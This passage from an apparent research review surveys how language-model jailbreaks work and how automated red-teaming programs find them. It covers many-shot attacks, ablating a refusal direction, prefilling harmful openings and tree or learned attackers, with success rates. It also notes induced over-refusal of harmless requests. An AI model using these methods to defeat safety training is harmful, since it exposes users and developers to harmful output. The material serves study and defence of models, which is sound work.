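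Real safety training had an effect like that of the change in C. Anil and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmless replies to attacks with up to ten examples, then tested them with up to 30. Harmful answers became less likely at the start, but α hardly changed. Reinforcement learning had the same effect. A warning placed around the user's prompt worked much better on one set of requests, cutting the success rate of a 205-example attack from 61% to 2%, though the researchers did not measure how it affected the model's usefulness.

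Anil and colleagues suspect that the attack works through in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Performance on ordinary tasks, such as trivia questions, also followed power laws. This resemblance is suggestive but not conclusive, because two processes can follow the same curve for different reasons. They showed mathematically that two simple mechanisms could produce a power law, and left it to others to look for them in real models.

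Both the number and the variety of examples mattered. Examples about discrimination alone did not get the model to answer requests involving deception, but examples from every category except deception worked as well as examples of deception. The model seems to have picked up a general pattern of answering harmful questions, but only when the examples were varied enough to suggest one.

Later evidence on scaling is mixed. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) found the same power law in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. *PANDAS* (2025), which tested models of about that size, found no consistent improvement in success as the number of examples grew, and suggests that small models may use long prompts less effectively. The results conflict less than they seem to, because the first study measured log-probabilities and the second counted successes. A harmful answer can become steadily more probable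 without the success rate rising smoothly.

### Predicting success from inside the model

Researchers with white-box access can also look at a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer for each token. They often use a probe, a small classifier trained to predict something from the activations.

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, trained linear and non-linear probes on models' activations to predict whether an attack would succeed before the model began its answer. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations, while a non-linear one can also respond to combinations of them. They ran 10,800 attempts, built from 35 attack methods and 300 harmful requests, on five open models with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters. On a test set with equal numbers of successes and failures, the probes were right more than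 80% of the time for three models and at least 70% of the time for the other two.

The probes may not have found what makes a jailbreak work. Success rates differ enormously between attack methods, and in an earlier version of the study by Kirch, Field and Casper (2024), the activations of attack prompts clustered by method. A probe could therefore do well just by identifying the method. When the researchers left one method out of training and tested the probe on it, accuracy was typically below 70%, and often worse than guessing. Ministral-8B, which had little safety training, was an exception.

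Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks succeed through different features of the prompt. The probes identify these features only as patterns in the activations, which nobody has translated into properties such as "polite" or "fictional" that a person could check by reading the prompt.

To find out whether the patterns cause anything, the researchers changed the activations in the direction that a probe associated with success. The earlier version, on Gemma-7B, shows how far prediction and control can come apart:

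| Probe | Accuracy | Attack success after pushing towards compliance | After pushing towards refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 93% | 26% | 12% |
| Non-linear | 87% | 74% | 6% |

The attack success rate was 17% without any change. The linear probe predicted more accurately, but the non-linear probe was far better at changing the model's behaviour. A probe's high accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether the feature it detects matters to that behaviour.

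Kirch and colleagues take this as evidence that the relevant features are non-linear. However, the linear method added the same set of numbers everywhere, while the non-linear method computed a new adjustment for each activation, step by step. Some of the non-linear method's advantage may come from this extra flexibility.

### How many directions control refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, had reached a much simpler picture by studying refusal itself. They averaged a model's activations over harmful instructions, did the same for harmless ones, and subtracted:

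r = (mean over harmful instructions) − (mean over harmless instructions)

The result, r, is a direction in the space of possible activations. The researchers calculated many such directions, at different layers and token positions, and chose the one that best controlled refusal. In 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters, removing this direction from the activations made the models answer harmful requests they had refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, one model refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that they might be dangerous.

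This is stronger evidence than a probe can give, because the researchers changed the direction and watched refusal change with it. Their results show that changing the direction can switch refusal on and off, but not that every jailbreak works by weakening the direction or that a single direction fully accounts for refusal.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, tested the claim on 11 kinds of refusal, including some unrelated to safety, such as declining a question because it is incomplete or asks for something the model can't do. Each kind had its own direction. The similarity between two directions, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, was typically between 0.4 and 0.6, and sometimes close to 0.

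Despite these differences, adding any of the directions had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse more harmful requests and more harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly changed how the model refused, such as by citing a policy or asking for clarification. Removing a direction revealed more of a difference. Without the safety direction, the model still refused about 30% to 50% of requests in the categories unrelated to safety. Experiments that only add directions can therefore make refusal look simpler than it is.

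According to the summary in *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions that can each control refusal. The single direction identified earlier is probably one effective way to control a mechanism with several parts. Still, nobody has overturned the original finding that removing this direction suppresses safety refusals.

### The first few words of a reply

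Refusal may also depend heavily on how an answer begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began its replies to 96.1% of 330 harmful requests with one of two stock refusal phrases. The base model, which had no safety training, also tended to continue a refusal that had been started for it. When the researchers began its replies with similar phrases, its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase.

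Safety training could therefore take a shortcut by changing only the opening. To see whether it does, Qi and colleagues took harmful answers and compared the predictions of the safety-trained and base models at each token. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p(v) × log [p(v) / q(v)]

Here p(v) is the safety-trained model's probability for token v, q(v) is the base model's, and the sum runs over every next token. D is zero when the models agree. It was large for the first few tokens of the answer and much smaller after that. When the researchers supplied the beginning of a harmful answer, the safety-trained models' rate of harmful continuations rose from near zero to over 50% as the supplied text grew longer.

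This explains why an attack that asks for an agreeable opening can work. The shortcut may arise because people who write training examples rarely start a harmful answer and then refuse to finish it, and because a model that always opens with a refusal is almost never penalised for what it would have said next. When Qi and colleagues added training examples that begin harmfully and turn into refusals, the model became more resistant to several attacks. This experiment is better evidence of a cause than the divergence measurements, which only show where two models differ.

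The format of an answer can have a similar effect. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports that requiring a multiple-choice letter suppresses refusal of questions about dangerous knowledge in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. A single letter leaves no room for the usual opening words of a refusal, although the paper looks for the explanation in the refusal direction.

Newer work qualifies the claim that safety is only a few tokens deep. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that models still carry an internal signal of harmfulness far into a harmful answer, although they don't act on it, and that the signal gets clearer as the answer goes on. It is hard to read from the answer's own tokens but easy if someone inserts the marker that normally opens an assistant's turn. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trained a model to assess a request and state a decision before answering, and the divergence then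 spread across the whole assessment, with a peak near the decision. So the shallow pattern depends on training, and developers can change it.

### Where the explanations compete

The two explanations from 2023 remain hypotheses, and *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes the reasons for these failures as insufficiently understood. One difficulty is that both explanations can often account for the same attack. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) treats a claim that a request is for research as a case of competing objectives, because the claim appeals to the model's helpfulness. But the model may instead have seen too few harmful requests with that framing during safety training. Both explanations could also account for a model continuing a harmful answer it has started, since its training in prediction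 favours carrying on and its safety training contained few examples of stopping.

One test of why an attack works is whether the model still recognises the harm when it complies. If it does, the attack can't have worked by hiding the harm. Zhao and colleagues (2025) found separate internal signals for harmfulness and refusal, and showed that a jailbreak can suppress the refusal signal while leaving the harmfulness signal in place. *HARC* (2026) found that the two signals diverge most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and proposed that some jailbreaks exploit this gap. By contrast, the work on Crescendo conversations found that models represented their own harmful answers as closer to benign text. Perhaps some attacks override a model's recognition of harm while others prevent it, which would fit Kirch and colleagues' finding that their probes performed poorly on unfamiliar attack methods.

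Even this test doesn't clearly show that competing objectives are the cause, because mismatched generalisation could also explain the result. A model might recognise harm in a coded message because it learned about harm from a vast range of text, yet never have learned to refuse when it recognises harm in a message written that way.

The explanations differ more clearly in what they imply about further training. If gaps in coverage are the problem, training on the missing kind of input should fix it. This roughly worked when Qi and colleagues trained a model to recover from harmful openings. But when models were trained on many-shot attacks, the attacks needed more examples to succeed, and their success still grew at the same rate as examples were added. Anil and colleagues think a lasting fix may be hard to achieve without also damaging the model's ability to learn from examples, which ordinary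 users rely on.

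## Tests of programs that search for a successful prompt

An attacker who knows why jailbreaks work still has to try prompts to find out which wording works on a particular model. Since 2023, researchers have written programs that do this automatically, using one language model to attack another. Most of these programs are designed to learn from failed attempts. But a program that learned nothing would also succeed more often if it made more attempts, so a good test has to separate the effect of learning from the effect of making more attempts.

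### The four steps of PAIR

Chao and colleagues named their program Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR). For each harmful request, the attacker model writes a prompt, the target answers, and the judge scores the prompt and answer. If the prompt failed, the attacker model revises it and the cycle repeats. Researchers were still using PAIR as a baseline in 2026.

Results depend a good deal on the attacking model. Against Vicuna, an open chat model from 2023, PAIR succeeded on 88% of requests with Mixtral as the attacker, 78% with Vicuna, and 69% with GPT-3.5, the largest of the three. Chao and colleagues suspect that safety training made GPT-3.5 a worse attacker and that it had more trouble keeping to the required format.

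The attacker model also assesses its progress with each revision. Without this assessment, the success rate on Vicuna fell from 93% to 87%, but the drop may be noise, since apparently the same full program scored 88% elsewhere in the paper. Removing the examples from the attacker's instructions had a clearer effect, lowering the rate to 76%.

### Breadth, depth and the query budget

PAIR can spend its queries on breadth, by running many separate streams that each start afresh, or on depth, by letting a few streams go through many revisions. With N streams of at most K rounds each, it makes at most N × K queries. Chao and colleagues settled on 30 streams of three rounds:

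30 × 3 = 90

PAIR's developers chose many short streams over a few long ones after testing streams of up to 12 rounds. Successes were most likely on the first or second query, and each further round added less. Performance fell in streams of more than 50 rounds because the attacker model got stuck repeating itself. A stream that succeeds on its first query has used no feedback, so much of PAIR's success seems to come from trying many different openings, and less from refining them.

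The obvious comparison was with Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, the token-level method that appends a string to the request and keeps changing it. Chao and colleagues ran GCG for 500 steps with 512 candidate strings at each step:

500 × 512 = 256,000

GCG's query count is about 2,800 times PAIR's maximum. This ratio exaggerates the difference in computation because the queries are of different kinds. Each PAIR query generates a whole answer from the target, while GCG mostly calculates how likely a candidate string is to produce a chosen answer, using a copy of the model that the attacker runs. PAIR's count also leaves out calls to the attacker model and the judge. Running time is a fairer measure. PAIR took an average of 34 seconds and about three cents to find a jailbreak for Vicuna, while GCG took 1.8 hours on a specialised processor, or about 190 times as long.

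### Success on the models of 2023 and early 2024

Chao and colleagues tested both programs on the same requests, but GCG only on the two models whose weights were available.

| Target | PAIR | PAIR's average queries per success | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 88% | 10.0 | 56% |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | 23.5 | n/a |
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | 33.0 | n/a |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 23.7 | n/a |
| Llama-2 | 4% | 56.0 | 2% |
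| Claude-1 | 3% | 13.7 | n/a |
| Claude-2 | 0% | none | n/a |

Developers have long since replaced all seven models, so these rates don't directly measure how vulnerable current ones are. The spread, from 0% to 88%, is still informative because every model was tested with the same program, requests and judge. Chao and colleagues attribute the difference to the more extensive safety training of Llama-2 and the Claude models.

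PAIR's prompts were also harder to filter out. A filter that blocks improbable text cut GCG's success on Vicuna from 56% to 3%, but PAIR's only from 88% to 81%. In this test the researchers reused prompts they had found on the undefended model, so an attacker who searched with the filter in place might do better with either method.

The transfer results were less one-sided. Among the prompts that succeeded on Vicuna, 27% of PAIR's also worked on GPT-4, compared with 4% of GCG's, but GCG's did slightly better on GPT-3.5, at 57% against 52%. Chao and colleagues think readable prompts usually transfer well because they exploit weaknesses shared by models trained on similar data.

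### Searching a tree

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) identified two weaknesses in PAIR. Its streams all begin from the same position, so the attacker model often repeats nearly the same opening prompt. Most of the model's prompts also drift off topic, so even a compliant answer would not give the attacker what they wanted.

Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) is a program that has the attacker model write several revisions of each prompt, which forms a branching tree. An evaluator model discards revisions that change the original request, and the program sends the rest to the target. It then keeps the prompts whose answers scored highest and branches again from those. PAIR corresponds to a single branch of this tree with nothing discarded.

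On 50 harmful requests, TAP succeeded against GPT-4 90% of the time with an average of 28.8 queries, while PAIR succeeded 60% of the time with 39.6. Against GPT-4o the rates were 94% and 78%, and TAP used fewer than half as many queries. Mehrotra and colleagues also removed each part of the program in turn, with GPT-4 Turbo as the target:

| Version | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
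| Full TAP | 84% | 22.5 |
| Without branching | 48% | 33.1 |
| Without discarding off-topic prompts | 72% | 55.4 |

Branching accounts for most of the gain in success, and discarding prompts saves queries. The result on discarding also shows that feedback can mislead an attacker, since the next prompt was more likely to be off topic when an off-topic prompt stayed in the attacker model's history.

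TAP could make up to 400 queries per request, an advantage unrelated to its design. PAIR seems to have been limited to 60, since it failed on every request to Llama-2 after an average of exactly 60. Against Claude 3 Opus, TAP succeeded on 60% of requests and PAIR on 24%, but TAP averaged 116 queries, nearly twice PAIR's apparent limit. On most other targets TAP averaged fewer queries than PAIR, though it could still make more on a difficult request.

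### Keeping what worked

PAIR and TAP start from scratch with each new request. *AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced a program of the same name that keeps a library of strategies from earlier attacks. The program compares pairs of attempts in which one scored higher, and a language model summarises what the better prompt did differently. The program files each summary under the target's reply to the weaker prompt. When a target later gives a similar reply, the program gives the attacker model the strategies that helped last time.

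AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on an average of 57.7% of requests across eight target models, compared with 26.0% for TAP and 22.8% for PAIR. Its successful attacks took an average of 6.7 queries, while successful attacks by TAP and PAIR averaged about 52.

The 6.7 queries leave out the cost of building the library. After a warm-up on 50 other requests, Liu and colleagues ran the program five times over all 400 requests in HarmBench, a standard benchmark, with up to 150 attempts per request each time. Before the final test, the program could therefore have made as many as

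5 × 400 × 150 = 300,000

attempts, although it stopped early whenever it succeeded. The final test then used the same 400 requests. Liu and colleagues gave the other programs the same total number of iterations, but repeating PAIR does not help it much, since it forgets everything between requests.

There is better evidence that the library generalizes. Its success rate fell by less than four percentage points on requests from other datasets. A library built only against Llama-2-7B, one of the hardest targets, succeeded on 39% of requests to Llama-3-8B and 48% of requests to Gemini Pro, with Llama-2-7B as the attacker and no further learning.

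Evolutionary search keeps complete prompts instead of strategies. The program by Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues evolves invented dialogues, and a judge grades each answer from 0 to 5. The program usually bases the next generation on high-scoring dialogues, but sometimes uses lower-scoring ones so that the search doesn't settle too early on one idea. The grades let it learn from partly harmful answers, which a yes-or-no judge would count as failures.

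Besides the 90% on gpt-oss-120b, this program got a nearly complete harmful answer to all 50 requests from each of three smaller open models. The study also tried 40 of the attacks found on gpt-oss-120b against commercial models. They succeeded 70% of the time against both GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, 15% against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 17.5% against Claude Opus 4.7. The study compared the program with Crescendo, human-written jailbreaks, encoded requests and plain requests. None of these is an automated search for a prompt, so the study does not show that evolution searches better than PAIR or TAP.

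### Attackers trained by reinforcement

In all these programs the attacker model stays the same, and only the text it reads changes. Researchers can instead train the model by reinforcement learning. It writes prompts for many requests, and training makes it more likely to write the kinds that succeeded.

*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports how well such training carries over to new goals, using Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Its success rate rose from 34% to 85% on the kinds of goals it had practised, but only from 21% to 29% on unfamiliar kinds. For some of the unfamiliar goals, neither the original nor the trained model ever succeeded, because a step in the pipeline had changed the goal's details before they reached the attacker model.

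*David vs. Goliath* (2026) reports a much larger gain from training an attacker against AI agents. On very difficult tasks not seen in training, the trained attacker succeeded in 67.0% of attempts, compared with 1.7% for an untrained attacker given written advice on strategy. With ten attempts per task, the success rates were 80.4% and 15.0%.

Comparing these two pairs of numbers shows what the training changed. If every attempt by the untrained attacker had an independent 1.7% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed with probability

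1 − 0.983¹⁰ ≈ 0.16

or 16%, close to the 15.0% in the study. The untrained attacker was making something like random guesses. By the same calculation, the trained attacker should have succeeded at almost every task within ten attempts, but it failed at about a fifth of them. Training apparently gave it an approach that nearly always works on most tasks and hardly ever on the rest. A red team that used only this attacker would keep finding the same weaknesses.

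*GPT-Red* (2026) used self-play, in which an attacker trains against defending models. On a set of indirect prompt injections, the resulting attacker had a higher average success rate than both human red-teamers and leading models that were only prompted to attack. The result may not carry over to jailbreaks.

### Learning during the attack

*Red-TTT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) continues training the attacker model during the attack, whereas an attacker trained only in advance stops learning when the attack begins. The attacker model writes a group of prompts, the target answers them, and a scoring program grades the results. Before the next group, the method adjusts a small set of weights added to the attacker model so that it is more likely to write prompts like the best ones. It resets these weights for every new request, so nothing carries over.

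Hu and colleagues chose a good baseline: the same attacker model with the same budget of 120 prompts but no change to its weights. They tested 200 HarmBench requests on four targets, using three ways of producing the prompts. One simply asked an untrained attacker model for them, another used an existing procedure for rewriting requests, and the last used a model already trained as an attacker. Red-TTT raised the average success rate from 55.9% to 72.4%, and improved all 12 combinations by between 9 and 23 percentage points. This table gives the average over the three ways of producing prompts:

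| Target | One attempt | PAIR | TAP | 120 attempts, no learning | Red-TTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 8.7% | 13.0% | 8.5% | 63.5% | 76.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.3% | 9.7% | 5.2% | 42.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 12.8% | 14.0% | 24.5% | 70.2% | 86.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.3% | 18.3% | 20.7% | 47.2% | 63.7% |

Most of the success came from repeated attempts. Going from one attempt to 120 without learning raised the average success rate from about 9% to 56%, and learning added another 16 points. But learning also seems to help with some requests on which repeated attempts fail. Of the requests on which the fixed attacker failed 120 times, Red-TTT succeeded on 23% to 69%, depending on the combination. In the one case where Hu and colleagues kept sampling from the fixed attacker, it needed about 17 times as many prompts to match Red-TTT.

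How the prompts were produced mattered as much as the learning. On all four targets, the rewriting procedure without learning beat Red-TTT when Red-TTT started from the untrained attacker.

The size of the improvement may be overstated because the scoring program that guided the learning used the same classifier as the final judge. The attacker could have learned to satisfy the classifier without producing more harmful answers. Hu and colleagues checked this by having a different model grade the answers to the untrained attacker's prompts, and Red-TTT still scored higher. The method was also fragile. For one combination, it scored 66% and the fixed attacker 49%, but versions with one part of the design changed scored between 46% and 56%. The budget counts prompts but not the computing needed to update the weights, and the method works only with an attacker model whose weights are available.

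PAIR's and TAP's results in the table are surprisingly poor. Both could make 120 attempts, yet TAP did worse than a single attempt in three of the 12 combinations. Hu and colleagues conclude that putting feedback in the attacker's prompt is less effective than using it to change the weights. But even if the feedback is useless, a program with 120 attempts should rarely do worse than one with a single attempt. The poor results may instead be due to a program's internal judge wrongly reporting a success, so that the program stopped and submitted a prompt that the final judge then rejected.

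### What the attacker gains from feedback

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) gives better evidence about feedback that the attacker model only reads. Its benchmark has 21 scenarios in which an attacker model tries to make a target break the rules of its task, for instance by revealing a password or approving a paper based on forged reviews. Most of the scenarios involve prompt injections or leaks of private data, not the harmful content that attackers usually seek through jailbreaks. The target keeps no memory between rounds, but the attacker model can read all its own earlier attempts and the target's replies.

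Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles. With every pairing meeting five times in each scenario, there were

3 × 3 × 21 × 5 = 945

contests, each lasting up to 15 rounds.

| Target | Success in the first round | Success within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The abstract by Jain and colleagues on the website of the machine learning conference ICML gives a slightly higher range after 15 rounds, 8.3% to 19.0%. Either way, a test that allowed one attempt would have found almost nothing.

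Because the target has no memory, the increase can't come from a conversation gradually wearing it down. But it could still come from having 15 attempts instead of one. If every attempt on Gemini had an independent 1% chance of success, 15 attempts would succeed with probability

1 − 0.99¹⁵ ≈ 0.14

or 14%, not far below the actual 16.8%. For the other two targets, a chance of 0.5% per attempt would produce about 7% after 15 rounds, and would quite often produce no successes in 315 first rounds. So the table alone does not show that the attacker models learned anything.

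Jain and colleagues tested this in a separate experiment with three scenarios. An attacker model that could read its history succeeded in 13 of 36 contests, compared with none of 36 when it had the same 15 attempts but no history. The samples are small, but a difference this large would hardly ever arise by chance.

The history contained both the attacker model's own prompts and the target's replies, and either could have helped. Without a record of its earlier prompts, the attacker model may have written nearly the same prompt 15 times, as PAIR's streams tend to do. To separate the effects of the prompts and the replies, a further experiment would have to show the attacker model its earlier prompts but hide the replies.

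This result and the one from Red-TTT differ on whether feedback in the prompt is useful. The difference may be partly due to the attacker models. Hu and colleagues used a model with about 7 billion parameters, while the main benchmark of Jain and colleagues used some of the most capable models available in early 2026, which are probably much better at using a long record to decide what to try next. The tasks may also matter, because a target handling a document or a password reveals more about how it works than one that simply refuses.

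Jain and colleagues also tested a target that remembered earlier rounds, which comes close to the comparison missing from the studies of multi-turn attacks. With the same instructions to the attacker model, attacks succeeded in 31 of 54 contests when every attempt went to a fresh session, but in only 17 of 54 when the target remembered earlier rounds. When the attacker model was given new instructions written for a continuing conversation, it succeeded in only 8 of 54. In these three scenarios, at least, separate messages worked better than a conversation. Perhaps a target that has seen earlier attempts is more likely to recognize the next one as an attack.

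When the researchers replayed successful sequences of prompts against the same target, 67% of the trials succeeded. Against other targets 12% did, though the rate differed by direction of transfer. Sequences found on GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while those found on Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in 6 of 114.

The three attacker models together found about twice as many distinct successful prompts as the best one found alone, but this also took three times as many contests. The attacker models sometimes refused to attack, so the benchmark can't show what an attacker willing to write anything would find.

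### Why published success rates disagree

The researchers who build a program usually also choose the targets, the budget, the judge and the programs to compare it with. Different teams can get very different results when they test the same program. For example, *Advancing Jailbreak Strategies* (Ahmed, Kandula and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher success rate for PAIR on Llama-3 than two other teams found on the 8-billion-parameter version of that model.

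| Program and target | Success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GCG on Llama-2-7B | 2% | Chao and colleagues |
| GCG on Llama-2-7B | 32.5% | Liu and colleagues |
| GCG on Llama-2-7B | 54% | Mehrotra and colleagues |
| PAIR on Llama-3 | 11% to 15% | Hu and colleagues |
| PAIR on Llama-3 | 16.6% | Liu and colleagues |
| PAIR on Llama-3 | 58.4% | Ahmed and colleagues |
| AutoDAN-Turbo on Llama-3-8B | 27.0% | Hu and colleagues |
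| AutoDAN-Turbo on Llama-3-8B | 60.5% to 62.6% | Liu and colleagues |

Some of these differences have ordinary explanations. Mehrotra and colleagues took the 54% from an earlier version of the paper by Chao and colleagues, who later changed both the requests and the judge. Ahmed and colleagues used a different benchmark from the other two teams. The Red-TTT study graded only the final prompt each program submitted and required that the answer not begin with a stock refusal, which may explain the gap for AutoDAN-Turbo. Unfamiliarity with the program probably doesn't explain it, because two of AutoDAN-Turbo's creators also worked on Red-TTT.

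The choice of targets can change the result just as much. With the same attacker model, AutoDAN-Turbo had an average success rate of 56.4% on one set of eight targets and 76.2% on a larger set. The larger set included many open models with little resistance. One of them, Solar, gave harmful answers to 61% of the requests when asked plainly, so many of the successes on it were not really jailbreaks. The larger set also included Claude 2.1, on which AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded only 1.6% of the time.

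Researchers also count queries differently. Chao and colleagues averaged them over successful attacks only, while Mehrotra and colleagues included failures, which makes the same program appear to need more queries. *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026) compares programs more fairly by giving them all the same attacker model and the same limit on queries to the target. Even in that comparison, AutoDAN-Turbo starts with a library that it built earlier by attacking Llama-2-7B with 150 other requests.

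A low success rate is especially hard to interpret because the attacker may have been weak. In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026), hand-written attacks on web-browsing agents failed in all 140 attempts. The researchers then tried a simple reinforcement-learning attacker, with at most five queries for each combination of task and starting prompt. They caution that its results set no upper limit on what a fully trained attacker, with orders of magnitude more queries, could achieve against the same models.

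## Programs that generate varied test prompts

A developer who wants to repair a model needs to find many different failures, because each may have a different cause, whereas an attacker who wants one harmful answer can stop at the first prompt that works. A thousand versions of one trick are little more useful to the developer than the first. A safety test made of them can mislead because it mostly measures resistance to that trick, and a model trained on them mostly learns to refuse it. *CoFiBreak* (2026), a study of variety in multi-turn attacks, describes both effects.

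Programs that search for only one successful prompt per request don't meet the need for varied test prompts. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 129 papers, notes that automated search methods often lack diversity.

### How an attacker comes to repeat itself

Suppose an attacker model can write three kinds of prompt, which succeed 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. Its average success rate is 80% if it uses them equally often and 90% if it uses only the first. Reinforcement learning that rewards only success therefore pushes the model towards the first kind, although the developer would learn more from seeing all three.

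Researchers usually add a penalty that keeps the attacker model close to the language model it started from, partly so that its prompts stay readable. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, write the standard objective as

maximise the average of R − β × D

R scores how harmful the target's reply is, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the attacker model and its starting point, and β is the weight of the penalty. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, give the solution. An attacker trained perfectly on this objective would write a prompt x with probability proportional to

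p₀(x) × exp(R(x) / β)

where p₀(x) is the starting model's probability of writing x and R(x) is the average score of the replies to it. Take two prompts that the starting model was equally likely to write, with average scores of 0.9 and 0.8. If β is 0.1, the trained attacker writes the better one e¹ ≈ 2.7 times as often. If β is 0.01, it does so e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000 times as often. A weak penalty thus lets a small difference in success crowd out almost everything else, while a strong one ties the attacker to a model that may be bad at attacking.

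In practice, training can produce an even narrower range of prompts. Hong and colleagues point out that once the attacker has found a few prompts that work, training reinforces those, and the attacker may never generate others that would have worked equally well.

### The first large study

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) encountered this problem in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, the first large study of one language model red teaming another. At DeepMind, they used Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, to write questions. A chatbot built from Gopher answered them, and a classifier decided whether each answer was offensive. The chatbot had been prompted to behave well rather than trained to refuse, so these questions were not jailbreaks in the strict sense.

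The researchers generated questions in four ways. In zero-shot generation, the simplest, they asked Gopher for questions without showing it any examples. In few-shot generation, they showed it examples from the first batch, favouring those that had drawn offensive replies. In supervised learning, they fine-tuned Gopher on the questions that had drawn such replies, and in reinforcement learning they then rewarded it for each offensive reply its questions drew.

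Zero-shot generation produced 500,000 questions, which drew 18,444 offensive replies (3.7%). Few-shot generation drew offensive replies more often, with about the same variety of questions. Supervised learning drew them as often as few-shot generation, but its questions were less varied. Reinforcement learning with a weak penalty drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". With a stronger penalty, its questions were about as varied and effective as those that paid human attackers had written for an earlier dataset.

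Even the least efficient method was useful. Perez and colleagues grouped its 18,444 successful questions into 100 clusters, which revealed specific faults, such as a tendency to go along with a questionable premise. They also listed the 100 phrases most strongly associated with offensive replies, and 37 of these did not occur in the human dataset. This suggests that the program found failures people had missed, although those people had been attacking other chatbots.

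The researchers could look for other harms by changing the instructions to Gopher or the check on the replies. They found 1,709 replies that repeated at least 13 consecutive words of training data. Of 100,000 replies to questions about phone numbers, 3,206 contained a number, and some of the numbers belonged to real people or helplines.

The classifier limits what such a study can find. People can review its false alarms, but they will probably never see a harmful reply that it missed. Perez and colleagues therefore recommend the method as a complement to manual testing.

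### Rewarding novelty

One remedy is to reward the attacker for trying something new. Hong and colleagues added a novelty reward that is larger when a prompt is less like the attacker's earlier ones, so repeating a prompt lowers its reward. They measured similarity in two ways. Self-BLEU counts the short word sequences that a prompt shares with the others. The second measure is the cosine similarity between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a sentence. It is close to 1 when two sentences mean nearly the same thing.

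The attacker also received a bonus for randomness, but randomness alone added little coverage. An attacker can choose at random from a small set of dissimilar prompts and never leave that set.

In a text-completion task, the curiosity-driven attacker drew about as many toxic replies as one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, but it used more varied prompts. Against models that follow instructions, its prompts were again more varied and also drew more toxic replies, apparently because exploration led it to better prompts. The attacker in these experiments was GPT-2, a very small model by current standards.

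Later researchers had mixed results with novelty rewards. According to *DiveR-CT* (2024), rewards based on an attacker's history encourage variety at first but become less effective as training continues. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* tested a similar reward and found that it made the attacker slightly less successful on the kinds of goals it had trained on and more successful on unfamiliar kinds. With some settings, training collapsed for reasons the researchers could not explain.

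### Keeping the best prompt of each kind

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) divides attacks into a grid of ten risk categories by ten styles and keeps one prompt in each of the 100 cells. A new prompt can replace only the one in its own cell, so a very successful prompt cannot displace those in other cells.

A smaller grid shows how this works. The scores are invented, and each is the chance that a prompt draws an unsafe reply.

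| Risk | Role play | Misspelling | Appeal to authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Violence | 0.7 | 0.1 | empty |
| Cybercrime | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The grid keeps eight prompts, whereas a search for the single best prompt would keep only the one that scored 0.9. A developer can see from the grid that the model is vulnerable to role play for every risk and that misspelling hardly works for any. If the program now rewrites the role-play prompt about fraud as an appeal to authority about violence, and the result scores 0.5, the program puts it in the empty cell. If another new prompt appeals to authority about cybercrime and scores 0.3, the program discards it because the prompt already in that cell scores 0.4.

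The grid also gives two measures of coverage. Eight of the nine cells (89%) contain a prompt, but only four (44%) contain one that succeeds more than half the time.

Rainbow Teaming chooses which prompts to keep by comparing replies directly instead of scoring them. A language model rewrites a prompt to fit a different cell of the grid, and the target model answers it. If a judge finds the answer more unsafe than the reply to the prompt already in that cell, the new prompt replaces the old one. After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the grid succeeded against two Llama chat models. The program did worse when it had to write every prompt from scratch, so a successful prompt in one cell evidently helps it find prompts for others.

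A full grid can still contain 100 rewordings of the same idea. To prevent this, Samvelyan and colleagues discarded any new prompt that was too similar to the one it came from. Without that filter, the success rate rose to 99%, but the average Self-BLEU score, which measures overlap between prompts, rose from 0.42 to 0.79.

The developer must also choose the categories in advance, so the grid has no place for kinds of attack nobody thought of. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) instead groups prompts into "species" by how similar their text is.

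### Separating the goal from the style

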